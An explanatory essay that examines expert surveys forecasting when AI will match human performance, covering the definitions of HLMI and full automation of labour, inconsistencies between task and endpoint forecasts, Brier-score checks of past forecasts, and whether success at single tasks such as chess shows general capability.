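# Whether AI performance on single tasks can stand in for general human-level capability, and what cognitive measures leave out

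## What expert surveys ask about AI and human performance

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence collect researchers' estimates of when machines will match or outdo people at specific kinds of work. Some questions cover one activity, such as translating a text or folding laundry. Others cover a whole occupation, and a few cover all occupations. Researchers answer in calendar years, which readers often take as dates for "human-level AI", even when the question was about something much narrower.

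The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and at the end of 2024. Most of its questions set a *task threshold*, a stated level of performance on a named task, usually in comparison with a particular group of people. A machine that passes one has shown *narrow capability*, which is skill at one task or a small family of tasks and need not carry over to others. Most readers want to know about *general capability*, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. If they read a date for surgery or translation as a date for general capability, they are using the threshold as a *proxy*, something one measures in place of what one wants to know, on the assumption that the first indicates the second. Whether that assumption holds depends first on what AI Impacts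 asked and whom it asked.

### Who answers

AI Impacts recruits survey participants by publication record. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey. The team contacted 1,634 people who had papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the next two surveys. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added four more venues and received replies from 2,778 people, 15% of those contacted.

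AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after they removed people they had invited by mistake.

The organisers try to avoid a sample full of enthusiasts and alarmists. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on its methods, they pay respondents about $50 each and keep the invitation vague. The 2023 email described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". This seems to have worked fairly well, since only 7.6% of that year's respondents reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive.

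The respondents are working researchers in machine learning, most of them at universities (82% in 2016). Portfolio repeats the organisers' warning that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest sample, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its names from. AI Impacts also doesn't select respondents for their knowledge of surgery, translation or publishing, so a date for "surgeon" is an estimate by people who know much more about AI than about surgery. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

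### From three guesses to one year

Each respondent answers only part of the questionnaire. In 2023, respondents each saw four of the survey's 39 tasks, chosen at random, so each task received around 250 estimates. The 2016 survey collected far fewer estimates per item, with a minimum of 24.

For each item, half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance at three fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

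The analysts then draw a curve for each person. They use the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero, climbs and levels off towards certainty, and they choose the version that comes closest to the person's three points by least squares. Write F₁(t) for the first respondent's fitted probability that the milestone arrives within t years, F₂(t) for the second's, and so on up to N respondents. The collective forecast is the plain average of the curves:

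F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half.

That date need not be one that any large group of researchers believes in. Suppose a survey had only two respondents, one nearly certain that a milestone will arrive within 20 years and the other nearly certain that it will take more than 40. Between years 20 and 40, the average of their probabilities would stay near one half, so the survey's 50% date would fall in a period that neither person thinks likely. Real samples produce smoother curves, but the headline year is still a property of the pooled curve.

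Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. Surveys can ask for the year by which an event reaches a fixed probability, or for the probability that it happens by a fixed year. A consistent respondent would give the same forecast either way, but for the broadest question in the 2023 survey, people given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people given fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2016. They found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing predicts better, so they average the two.

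Analysts can also pool the answers in more than one defensible way. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers by merging the survey's two broadest questions, letting the individual curves take more flexible shapes, and using the median across respondents instead of the mean. This gives a 50% chance in 2073, while the earlier method, applied to the same answers, gives 2047 for one of those questions and 2110 for the other. A single year from these surveys therefore depends a good deal on the analyst's choices, and differences of a few years between questions or survey rounds deserve little weight.

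### Thirty-nine tasks

The narrowest questions ask when each of 39 tasks will become "feasible". Grace and colleagues told respondents that a task is feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to.

This condition is weaker than it may sound, because it can be met before anyone has built the system, let alone sold it. A lab demonstration is enough to show that the condition has been met. Without one, the question stays open, because labs may have had other priorities. Checking an old forecast against today's products therefore applies a stricter standard than the respondents had in mind.

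Many of the tasks on the list are games (Go, poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds and several versions of Atari). Others involve language (transcribing speech, reading a text aloud, translating, writing a high-school history essay), mathematics (the Putnam competition for undergraduates, publishable theorems, a Millennium Prize problem), or programming and AI research, including fine-tuning a language model and replicating a machine-learning paper. Four tasks need a body or something like one: folding laundry, assembling LEGO from instructions, installing the wiring in a house, and running a five-kilometre city race as a two-legged robot.

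The human comparison group changes from item to item, so a forecast that AI will exceed human performance at a task by a given year is incomplete unless we know which humans it refers to. One Atari question compares AI with a professional game tester, and another requires it to beat a novice at half the games after only twenty minutes of play. The race item calls for superhuman speed, while a fluent amateur's level is enough for the translation item. Some items name no comparison group and describe a product, such as a working payment website. In 2016 Grace and colleagues captioned their chart of milestones as a chart of expert or professional performance, which fits an item about surgeons but hardly fits one that compares AI with a beginner.

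None of the 39 tasks involves art criticism or any other exercise in telling good work from bad. The closest tasks are producing a new song that passes for the work of a particular artist, a Top 40 pop song, and fiction that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list. Success in the first depends on resemblance to the artist's work, and in the other two on commercial performance. A program could write a hundred novels, one of which sells, without being able to pick out that one beforehand. Forecasts for these tasks therefore give no direct information about when a machine might judge a novel or a song as well as a good critic does.

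### Four occupations

A separate set of questions in the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) covers truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents estimate how many years will pass before each of these "present-day occupations will be fully automatable", again at a small, an even and a high chance. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable and estimate when that will happen.

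Under the survey's definition, an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". Unlike the general definition of a feasible task, this one includes a condition on cost. It also applies to a whole job rather than a single task. A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, deals with complications and runs a team, so a robot that is excellent only at suturing would not meet the definition.

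The 2016 abstract lists tasks and occupations in a single series of dates, from translation through truck driving to surgery. Readers who saw the results only in that form, probably most of them, could not tell that "writing a bestselling book" and "working as a surgeon" came from questions in different formats. Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that the difference in format may have influenced the answers.

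### Two endpoints

The survey's broadest questions concern all human work. AI Impacts asks about this in two ways and gives each respondent only one of them.

*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The other endpoint, *full automation of labour* (FAOL), arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that human scientific activity continues without major disruption.

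Both also exclude aspects of the work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as jury service. This is sensible, since otherwise jury service alone could prevent HLMI from ever being reached. But each respondent has to decide which parts of a task a human does better merely by being human and which parts depend on skill. That is easy enough for jurors but not for a hospice nurse, a priest or a stage actor, so two researchers could split the same job differently and give different dates without disagreeing about AI.

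Grace and colleagues wrote the HLMI definition to capture what people mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI", as opposed to "narrow AI", but it fits that purpose oddly. It requires much more than human-level ability, because machines must beat the specialists in every task, and no human can do every task. It also may not require generality. Because the definition refers to "machines" in the plural, a huge collection of specialised systems, one for each task in the economy and none good at anything else, would technically meet it, although most respondents probably picture something more unified.

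### The dates

People still quote the figures from the 2016 survey. Its respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at translation by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049, and surgery by 2053.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years, and some, such as building a payment-processing site from scratch, by 2028. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems. The expected dates for automating the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople were later than in the 2016 survey, while the date for AI researchers was earlier.

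For the endpoints, the four rounds give these years at even odds:

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | Portfolio |

The dates in the two columns are more than fifty years apart in every round, which is strange given how similar the definitions are. Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, while Grace and colleagues give 2060, a negligible difference. Portfolio's article gives no dates for tasks or occupations in the fourth round. According to the article, the answers were more than eighteen months old when AI Impacts published them, so the newest row of the table shows what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

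Single years also hide how widely respondents' forecasts varied. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In 2016 respondents with a first degree from Asia gave it a 50% chance within 30 years, while those with one from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. Seniority and citation counts did not predict their forecasts. A 44-year gap between two groups of qualified researchers is a good reason to treat 2061 or 2042 as the middle of a wide range of opinion.

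### Where other surveys put the endpoint

AI Impacts took the term HLMI from an earlier survey and changed its definition. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) had asked about machines able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Their median respondent gave such machines a 50% chance of existing by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. This definition allows for some professions that machines can't do, and a typical human is a lower standard than someone who does the job for a living. Grace and colleagues said in 2016 that their own definition was more demanding and that surveys using the looser one should find earlier dates.

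In *Forecasting Extreme Labor Displacement* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee instead asked AI practitioners about percentages of the tasks that people currently do for pay. Using a percentage prevents any single awkward task from delaying the endpoint, but someone still has to decide what counts as one task.

The most recent of these definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines the endpoint as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The same people also answered a much narrower question about software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would succeed at these tasks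 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster put the date at 2028. These dates apply only to software tasks, not to other non-physical work.

| Survey | What it counts | What machines must manage |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Tasks | Every one, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | Occupations | Every one, better and more cheaply than human workers |
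| Müller and Bostrom | Professions | Most of them, at least as well as a typical human |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Tasks that people do for pay | A stated percentage |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mainly non-physical occupations | Every one, better than a 90th-percentile professional |

These are different events, and a task can matter to one but be irrelevant to another. For example, HLMI cannot arrive while human surgeons are still better or cheaper at any part of operating. Müller and Bostrom's endpoint could arrive with every surgeon still at work, since "most professions" need not include surgery. The Forecasting Research Institute's endpoint presumably excludes surgeons because their work is largely physical. How the forecast date for "surgeon" bears on general capability therefore depends on which definition is used.

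Specialists also confuse survey definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2047 as the year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, cites the survey's results but defines HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's words, as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. Readers who rely on that definition will wrongly conclude that the researchers expected machines of roughly average competence by 2047.

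## Whether forecasts for single tasks fit forecasts for general capability

HLMI covers every task, so it cannot arrive until AI can do each one. Yet researchers' pooled answers put HLMI earlier than single tasks in several cases, once by half a century or more.

### The slowest task sets the limit

Take any future in which HLMI has arrived by 2050. In that future machines can also translate, operate on patients and do AI research, since those are all tasks. The futures with HLMI by 2050 are therefore a subset of the futures with machine surgery by 2050, and a subset can't be more probable than the set that contains it. Write H(t) for the probability of HLMI by year t, and p₁(t), p₂(t) and so on for the probability that machines can do each task by then. It follows that

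H(t) ≤ the smallest of p₁(t), p₂(t), …, pₙ(t)

Someone who gives machines a 30% chance of being able to perform surgery by 2040 can give HLMI at most a 30% chance by then, however sure they are about translation. Likewise, the year by which they give HLMI a 50% chance can't be earlier than the latest such year for any single task.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should normally be later than the date for the hardest single task, because HLMI requires success at every task. If two tasks each have a 50% chance of being achieved by 2050 and are independent, the chance of achieving both by then is only 25%. The dates for HLMI and the hardest task can match only if success at that task more or less guarantees success at all the others.

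If one task has a late forecast date, HLMI must also be late, but an early date for a task means only that one obstacle will be removed early. A forecast of machine translation by 2024 therefore implies nothing about when HLMI will arrive, and the tasks expected to take longest provide most of the information about its timing.

Most of the survey's task items require less than HLMI does, so the constraint should easily hold. One exception is solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions with a million-dollar reward. Machines could be better than mathematicians at every part of their work and still fail to solve one.

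### Tasks that researchers put after HLMI

The 2016 answers about AI research violate the constraint by a wide margin. Grace and colleagues grouped the job forecasts by the region where respondents took their first degree. For two of those regions, the table compares the job forecasts with the HLMI forecasts, both given as the number of years after 2016 until a 50% chance.

| First degree from | HLMI | AI researcher | All occupations |
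|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 109 | 104 |
| North America | 74 | 124 | 169 |

European respondents expected the automation of AI researchers' work to take 80 years, while the whole sample expected HLMI in 45. Read literally, these forecasts mean that people would still have to do AI research for decades after machines could do every task better than people. Because HLMI would include the ability to do AI research, the 80-year forecast would put HLMI near the end of this century at the earliest, while the 45-year forecast would mean machines could do AI research by 2061.

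The respondents may have thought of a researcher's job as more than a list of tasks, since somebody has to decide which problems are worth working on. The definition of HLMI doesn't allow for that distinction, because human workers make those decisions too. Research was also the respondents' own job, whereas their forecast for surgeons, 31 to 46 years, causes no conflict in the pooled results.

In the Asian row, the date for all occupations is five years earlier than the date for AI researchers, even though AI research is one of those occupations. The subgroup is small enough that this could be noise.

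In 2023, the forecasts that fit poorly with the one for HLMI were mathematical. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents put publishable theorems 22 years away, HLMI 24 years away, and the solution of a Millennium Prize kind of problem 27 years away. The mismatch had grown by the next round. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives about 2054 as the median forecast for such a problem at the end of 2024, twelve years after that round's date for HLMI. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, for the reason already given, but anyone who holds both must believe that machines better than every living mathematician would probably need another decade or so to solve one.

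### One endpoint, two dates

The answers to the survey's two broadest questions also don't fit together. A job consists of tasks, so full automation of labour (FAOL) should arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents put FAOL 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023. In the round from the end of 2024 the gap was 56 years, and Portfolio reports that the organisers still don't know why it is so large.

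Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and suggest possible reasons for it. The words "task" and "occupation" may simply draw different answers to the same question, which would make the gap a pure framing effect. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions make them. The questionnaire also treats the two endpoints differently, since the instruction to assume undisrupted science comes only with HLMI and the questions about particular jobs come only before FAOL.

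The instruction about disruption can't explain much unless researchers think a collapse of science is very likely. The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. The question about the last job to go comes just before FAOL, and it makes respondents find the slowest item and start from there, as the constraint requires. People with the HLMI question get no such prompt and may picture a fairly typical task instead. If so, the FAOL dates are more coherent than the HLMI dates, though not necessarily more accurate. A survey could test this by asking some people to name the slowest task before they give a date for HLMI.

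Some respondents may also widen the gap by misreading the FAOL question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question excludes adoption. If specialists reviewing the literature misread the question, some respondents answering quickly probably did too.

Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, found that individual forecasts of FAOL for 2080 and 2100 fall into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The HLMI forecasts don't split this way. The FAOL date of 2116 thus lies between the views of people who expect full automation this century and those who almost rule it out, and the second group may account for much of the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates.

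Adamczewski merged the two questions partly because readers will quote a single figure anyway. He looked at the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and the seventh gave both.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The gap between tasks and occupations is separate from the one between supplying a year and supplying a probability. Adamczewski's tables of unprocessed answers from 2023 show both at once:

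| Endpoint | Median answer for years until a 50% chance | Median answer for chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% |
| FAOL | 70 | 2% |

If the answers were consistent, the HLMI row would show 20 years and 50%. Even when the format is the same, the median respondent puts FAOL fifty years after HLMI, so the format can't explain the gap between them.

Narrower questions show the same pattern, so vague endpoints alone don't seem to explain it. For retail salespeople, the median forecast among respondents who were given a year and asked for a probability was an even chance by 2043. Among those asked for the year instead, about 85% gave one before 2043. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a similar effect in *Forecasting AI Progress*, from a survey they ran in late 2019. Respondents who supplied years gave timelines for HLMI 57% shorter than those who supplied probabilities.

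Zhang and colleagues also loosened the definition of HLMI. They asked new respondents when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition leaves out the hardest tenth of tasks, which would be the last that machines could do, so it should have produced a much earlier date. Instead, the pooled date was 2060, compared with 2058 under the stricter definition when the team reprocessed the 2016 answers with the same statistical method. Three years had passed between the surveys and the samples differed, but many respondents seem to have given a date for "human-level AI" in general without checking which tasks the definition covered.

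### Whether different respondents explain the mismatch

A defender of the surveys can reply that the conflict is between groups, and that individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different people answered the HLMI and FAOL questions. The pooled forecast is also not any one person's opinion, so perhaps it does not have to be coherent.

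Different groups answered the two questions, so these results don't show that any individual researcher was inconsistent. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, and in 2023 the groups were large, with 1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Random groups of that size from one population should give nearly the same answer to the same question, so the 69-year difference shows that the population as a whole answers differently when the wording changes. Small samples are a better explanation for the results on some of the 2016 task items.

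If every respondent gives HLMI a probability no higher than that of any single task, the average forecast must also follow this rule, and so must the median for each year. This makes the point about averages weaker than it sounds. For example, suppose one researcher gives surgery a 60% chance by 2050 and HLMI 40%, and another gives surgery 20% and HLMI 10%. Both forecasts are coherent, and so are their averages, 40% for surgery and 25% for HLMI.

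Pooling can still produce a false contradiction when analysts treat two questions differently, for example by comparing the median answer to one with an averaged curve for the other. Distortions from curve-fitting can also produce one. Either might explain the three-year gap between HLMI and the Millennium Prize item in 2023, but neither comes close to explaining the 2016 result for AI research.

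### How the dates moved between surveys

For most of the series, the forecast dates for single tasks and for general capability haven't moved together from one round to the next. They should move roughly together if researchers base their view of general capability on their views of tasks. The task column for 2016 to 2022 comes from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the median answers. The other figures come from Grace and colleagues.

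| Period | Shared tasks | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 27 of 32 later | 1 year earlier | 28 years later |
| 2022 to 2023 | 21 of 32 earlier, by 1 year on average across all 32 | 13 years earlier | 48 years earlier |
| 2016 to 2023 | 15 of 18 later | 14 years earlier | 20 years earlier |

Taken alone, the changes in forecasts for single tasks between 2016 and 2023 suggested that researchers were losing confidence in AI, but the forecasts for general capability suggested the opposite.

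Some of this difference could arise even if the forecasts were consistent. Respondents expected most tasks within about ten years, and a task that is five years away can't move thirteen years closer. Fourteen months passed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a date one year earlier means that the remaining wait shrank by a little over two years. The date for HLMI also depends only on the slowest tasks, so it could change a lot while the dates for easier tasks stayed the same.

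But forecasts for the slowest tasks didn't move with forecasts for HLMI either. Between 2016 and 2022, in Alexander's table, the date for publishable theorems came forward by 29 years and the date for the Putnam competition by 24, while the date for HLMI moved by one. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people who had also answered in 2016, and among them the date for HLMI slipped from 2062 to 2076. Yet their 2019 respondents expected a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, where the 2016 respondents had said 2059, and also expected LEGO assembly and a Top 40 song sooner. With so few people matched, the change in HLMI isn't statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the two kinds of forecast can move in opposite directions among the same people.

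### How the task forecasts turned out

Forecasts can be inaccurate even when they are consistent with each other, and an inconsistent set can still be right about the parts whose dates have passed. Enough time has passed to check many of the 2016 task forecasts.

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each event, take the forecast probability f and an outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared differences over N events:

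B = [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_N − o_N)²] / N

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

In February 2023 a researcher scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 tasks. He used the median answers from respondents who had given years to estimate the chance that each task would be feasible 5.5 years after the survey, and allowed one more year for a lab to build the system. He rounded chances that fell between the survey's fixed levels of 10%, 50% and 90% down to the lower level, and counted a task as done only if someone had done it publicly. He judged that ten tasks had been done, while respondents had expected about nine. The forecasts' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if respondents had multiplied every waiting time by 1.5, and 0.29 if they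 had divided every waiting time by 1.5.

So respondents were about right on the overall pace, but they were only somewhat able to tell likely tasks from unlikely ones. Four of the eight tasks they gave at least a 50% chance had been done, compared with six of the 24 they thought less likely. Since ten of the 32 tasks had been done, a person who gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody in 2016 could have known to pick 31%.

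The verdicts are open to argument. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions, and it didn't play from a video of the screen as the item required. The verdict on transcription depends on whether software copes with accents and background noise as well as a typical person does. In the Python item, the system is given only a specification and some examples, and reviewers disagreed about whether a model trained on vast amounts of public code qualifies. Angry Birds may have remained unbeaten only because no well-funded lab cared to try, so it could have been "feasible" all along. A single verdict can change the score considerably. Counting the high-school essay as done worsens it from 0.21 to 0.24, which is barely better than answering 50% on every item.

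Alexander counts the essay as achieved in 2023, the year of the median forecast. By his tally, respondents in 2016 predicted six tasks too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. His verdicts are also inconsistent, since he marks video reconstruction and transcription as achieved when he scores the 2016 survey but as not achieved when he scores the next one.

The 2022 respondents did far worse. AI achieved nine tasks on Alexander's list, all earlier than respondents expected. For eight of the nine, they had put the chance of success that early below 10%. AI had already done some of the tasks before the survey. Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019, yet respondents three years later predicted success at that level for 2027. Questions about tasks AI had already done can't explain all the errors, because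 ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, in the view of Alexander's judges, met five more milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away.

Alexander thinks that many respondents give a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard problem, whatever year they are asked. The median slip in forecast dates between the 2016 and 2022 surveys was three years, compared with six if respondents had done only this and zero if they had had fixed dates in mind. On this account, the 2016 group was partly lucky, since "about six years" happened to be right in 2016 but was badly wrong in 2022. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did.

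More recent forecasts have mostly been too slow as well. In October 2026, Todd scored his own and other people's predictions, many of them made for a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In August 2025 he had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person three hours, and models reached that level in April.

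These misses are not independent, since a single burst of progress in mathematics and code would produce them all. Todd is also assessing his own work alongside other people's. Still, the misses are in the same direction as the results for 2022.

### What success on tasks allows one to infer

A good score on task forecasts would lend some support to the HLMI date if both rested on the same understanding of AI progress, but there is little evidence that they do. The forecasts that have come due mostly looked five or ten years ahead, and skill at that range may not extend to forty years. The Brier score is also an average, whereas the HLMI date depends on the last task AI learns to do. A forecaster could score very well by being right about 31 tasks, yet get the HLMI date badly wrong by misjudging the hardest one.

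Respondents in 2016 got the number of tasks roughly right, a useful skill for forecasting when AI will be able to do a given percentage of tasks. Forecasting when it will be able to do every task requires knowing which will be last, and a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 is poor evidence that respondents can predict that.

Researchers' forecasts for many single tasks have recently been too late, so it seems fair to move the forecast for HLMI somewhat earlier. But up to early 2023, the quick progress was in writing and code, while games and robotics lagged behind the forecasts, and a lagging area would hold HLMI back. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks.

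Mathematics may be the clearest case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and Todd thinks validation could take several years. If the proof holds, AI has done a task before HLMI that researchers had expected twelve years after it, while people still do plenty of work better or more cheaply than machines.

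## When success at one task is evidence of general ability

OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem tempts people to skip the forecasts and reason from the achievement itself. Any person who solved that problem could presumably also learn to drive, follow a novel and plan a holiday, so a machine that solves it must be capable across the board too. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

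1. People who can do the task have general capability.
2. Nothing can do the task without general capability.
3. So a machine that does the task has general capability.

The first premise is roughly true of many intellectual tasks, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces back to 1904. However, according to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), intelligence tests can measure broad abilities, as they are meant to, only if the tasks are new to the people who take them. If a student has memorised the answer sheet, a high score is not evidence of ability. AI developers often build or train a system for the same task they then test it on.

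The conclusion follows directly from the second premise, and the first premise only makes the second look plausible. Everyone who has proved a theorem did it with a human brain, which also lets people speak, recognize faces and climb stairs. We therefore can't tell from human cases whether proving a theorem requires those other abilities.

People who argue this way often slide between three claims about a task:

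- **It requires general capability.** No system that lacks general capability could do the task, by any method.
- **It suffices for general capability.** Anyone who had a machine that does the task could, with little extra work, get it to do everything else.
- **It goes with general capability.** Most of the systems known to do the task, which usually means people, also have general capability.

If a task requires general capability, a machine that succeeds at it must have that capability. Defending this claim means ruling out every shortcut, including the ones nobody has thought of yet. If the task suffices for general capability, a machine that succeeds could easily be developed into a generally capable one, and anyone who claims this has to explain how to convert it into a machine that does the other tasks. Showing that success at a task merely goes with general capability only requires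 counting cases, but a correlation found in people is a poor guide to machines.

None of these claims follows from the definition of HLMI, under which success at one task only removes one obstacle.

### AI-complete tasks

Researchers call a task *AI-complete* if they believe that no machine could do it without general capability, so that solving it would amount to solving AI. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with *NP-complete* problems in the theory of computation. Computer scientists can convert every problem in a class called NP into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would be a fast method for the whole class. Erik Mueller similarly claimed in a 1987 thesis that if we could solve any one AI problem, we could solve all the others.

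The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later proposed a formal definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and a reasonably fast procedure can convert any other AI problem into it.

AI-complete problems are less like NP-complete problems than the name implies. Any NP-complete problem can provably be converted into any other, but nobody has a procedure for turning a legal dispute into a driving problem, even though driving is usually listed as AI-complete. Translation is usually listed too, and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that it requires knowledge of the world.

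The Turing test comes closest to fitting the definition. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to work out which is which. The judge can type almost any question, so the test can cover almost any intellectual problem, but only if the judge raises it. A machine that goes undetected through five minutes of small talk hasn't faced the hard questions, and typed questions can't test physical skills such as folding a shirt.

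Calling a task AI-complete therefore means conjecturing that no system can do it without general ability. Such a conjecture can seem safe for decades and then quickly be proved wrong.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, published a paper on chess programs. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". A game of chess can continue in far too many ways for any machine to examine them all, so they expected a strong program to play much as people do, using rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves. A machine that could do this well might use similar methods on other problems.

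Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. A program that could do so might be built, he thought, but it would be generally intelligent, and it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. His guess implies that chess at that level requires general capability, which a single unbeatable program that only played chess would refute.

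IBM's Deep Blue showed that a machine could excel at chess without general ability. It examined around 200 million positions per second on chips designed for chess, and it had no use outside the game. In 1996 it won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match, and it won the rematch the following year. After the first match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

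Hofstadter's concession gives up only the second premise. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that no machine could examine every continuation, but they were wrong to suppose that the alternative had to resemble human thought. A machine could reach the top level of chess by examining an enormous number of continuations and judging the resulting positions fairly crudely.

Test designers can try to prevent a shortcut like this one. The Go item in the AI Impacts surveys requires a program to defeat the best players after training on no more games than those players have played. In notes to the item, Grace and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in the lifetime of Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016. A program that met the condition would have to learn from experience about as efficiently as a person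 does. That efficiency would be more interesting than its playing strength, but the program might still be unable to do anything except play Go.

### How much a pass is worth

Few tasks come with a proof that they have no shortcuts, so in practice success is a matter of more or less evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose a system is either general or specialised, and write P(general) for the probability we gave to its being general before the test. After it passes, the probability becomes

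P(general | pass) = P(pass | general) × P(general) / [P(pass | general) × P(general) + P(pass | specialised) × P(specialised)]

For example, a system might have a 20% chance of being general before the test, and a general system might pass 90% of the time. If a specialised system would pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is general to (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43%. If a specialised system would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 0.18 / 0.82, or about 22%.

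| Chance that a specialised system passes | Probability that the system is general, after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 2.5% |

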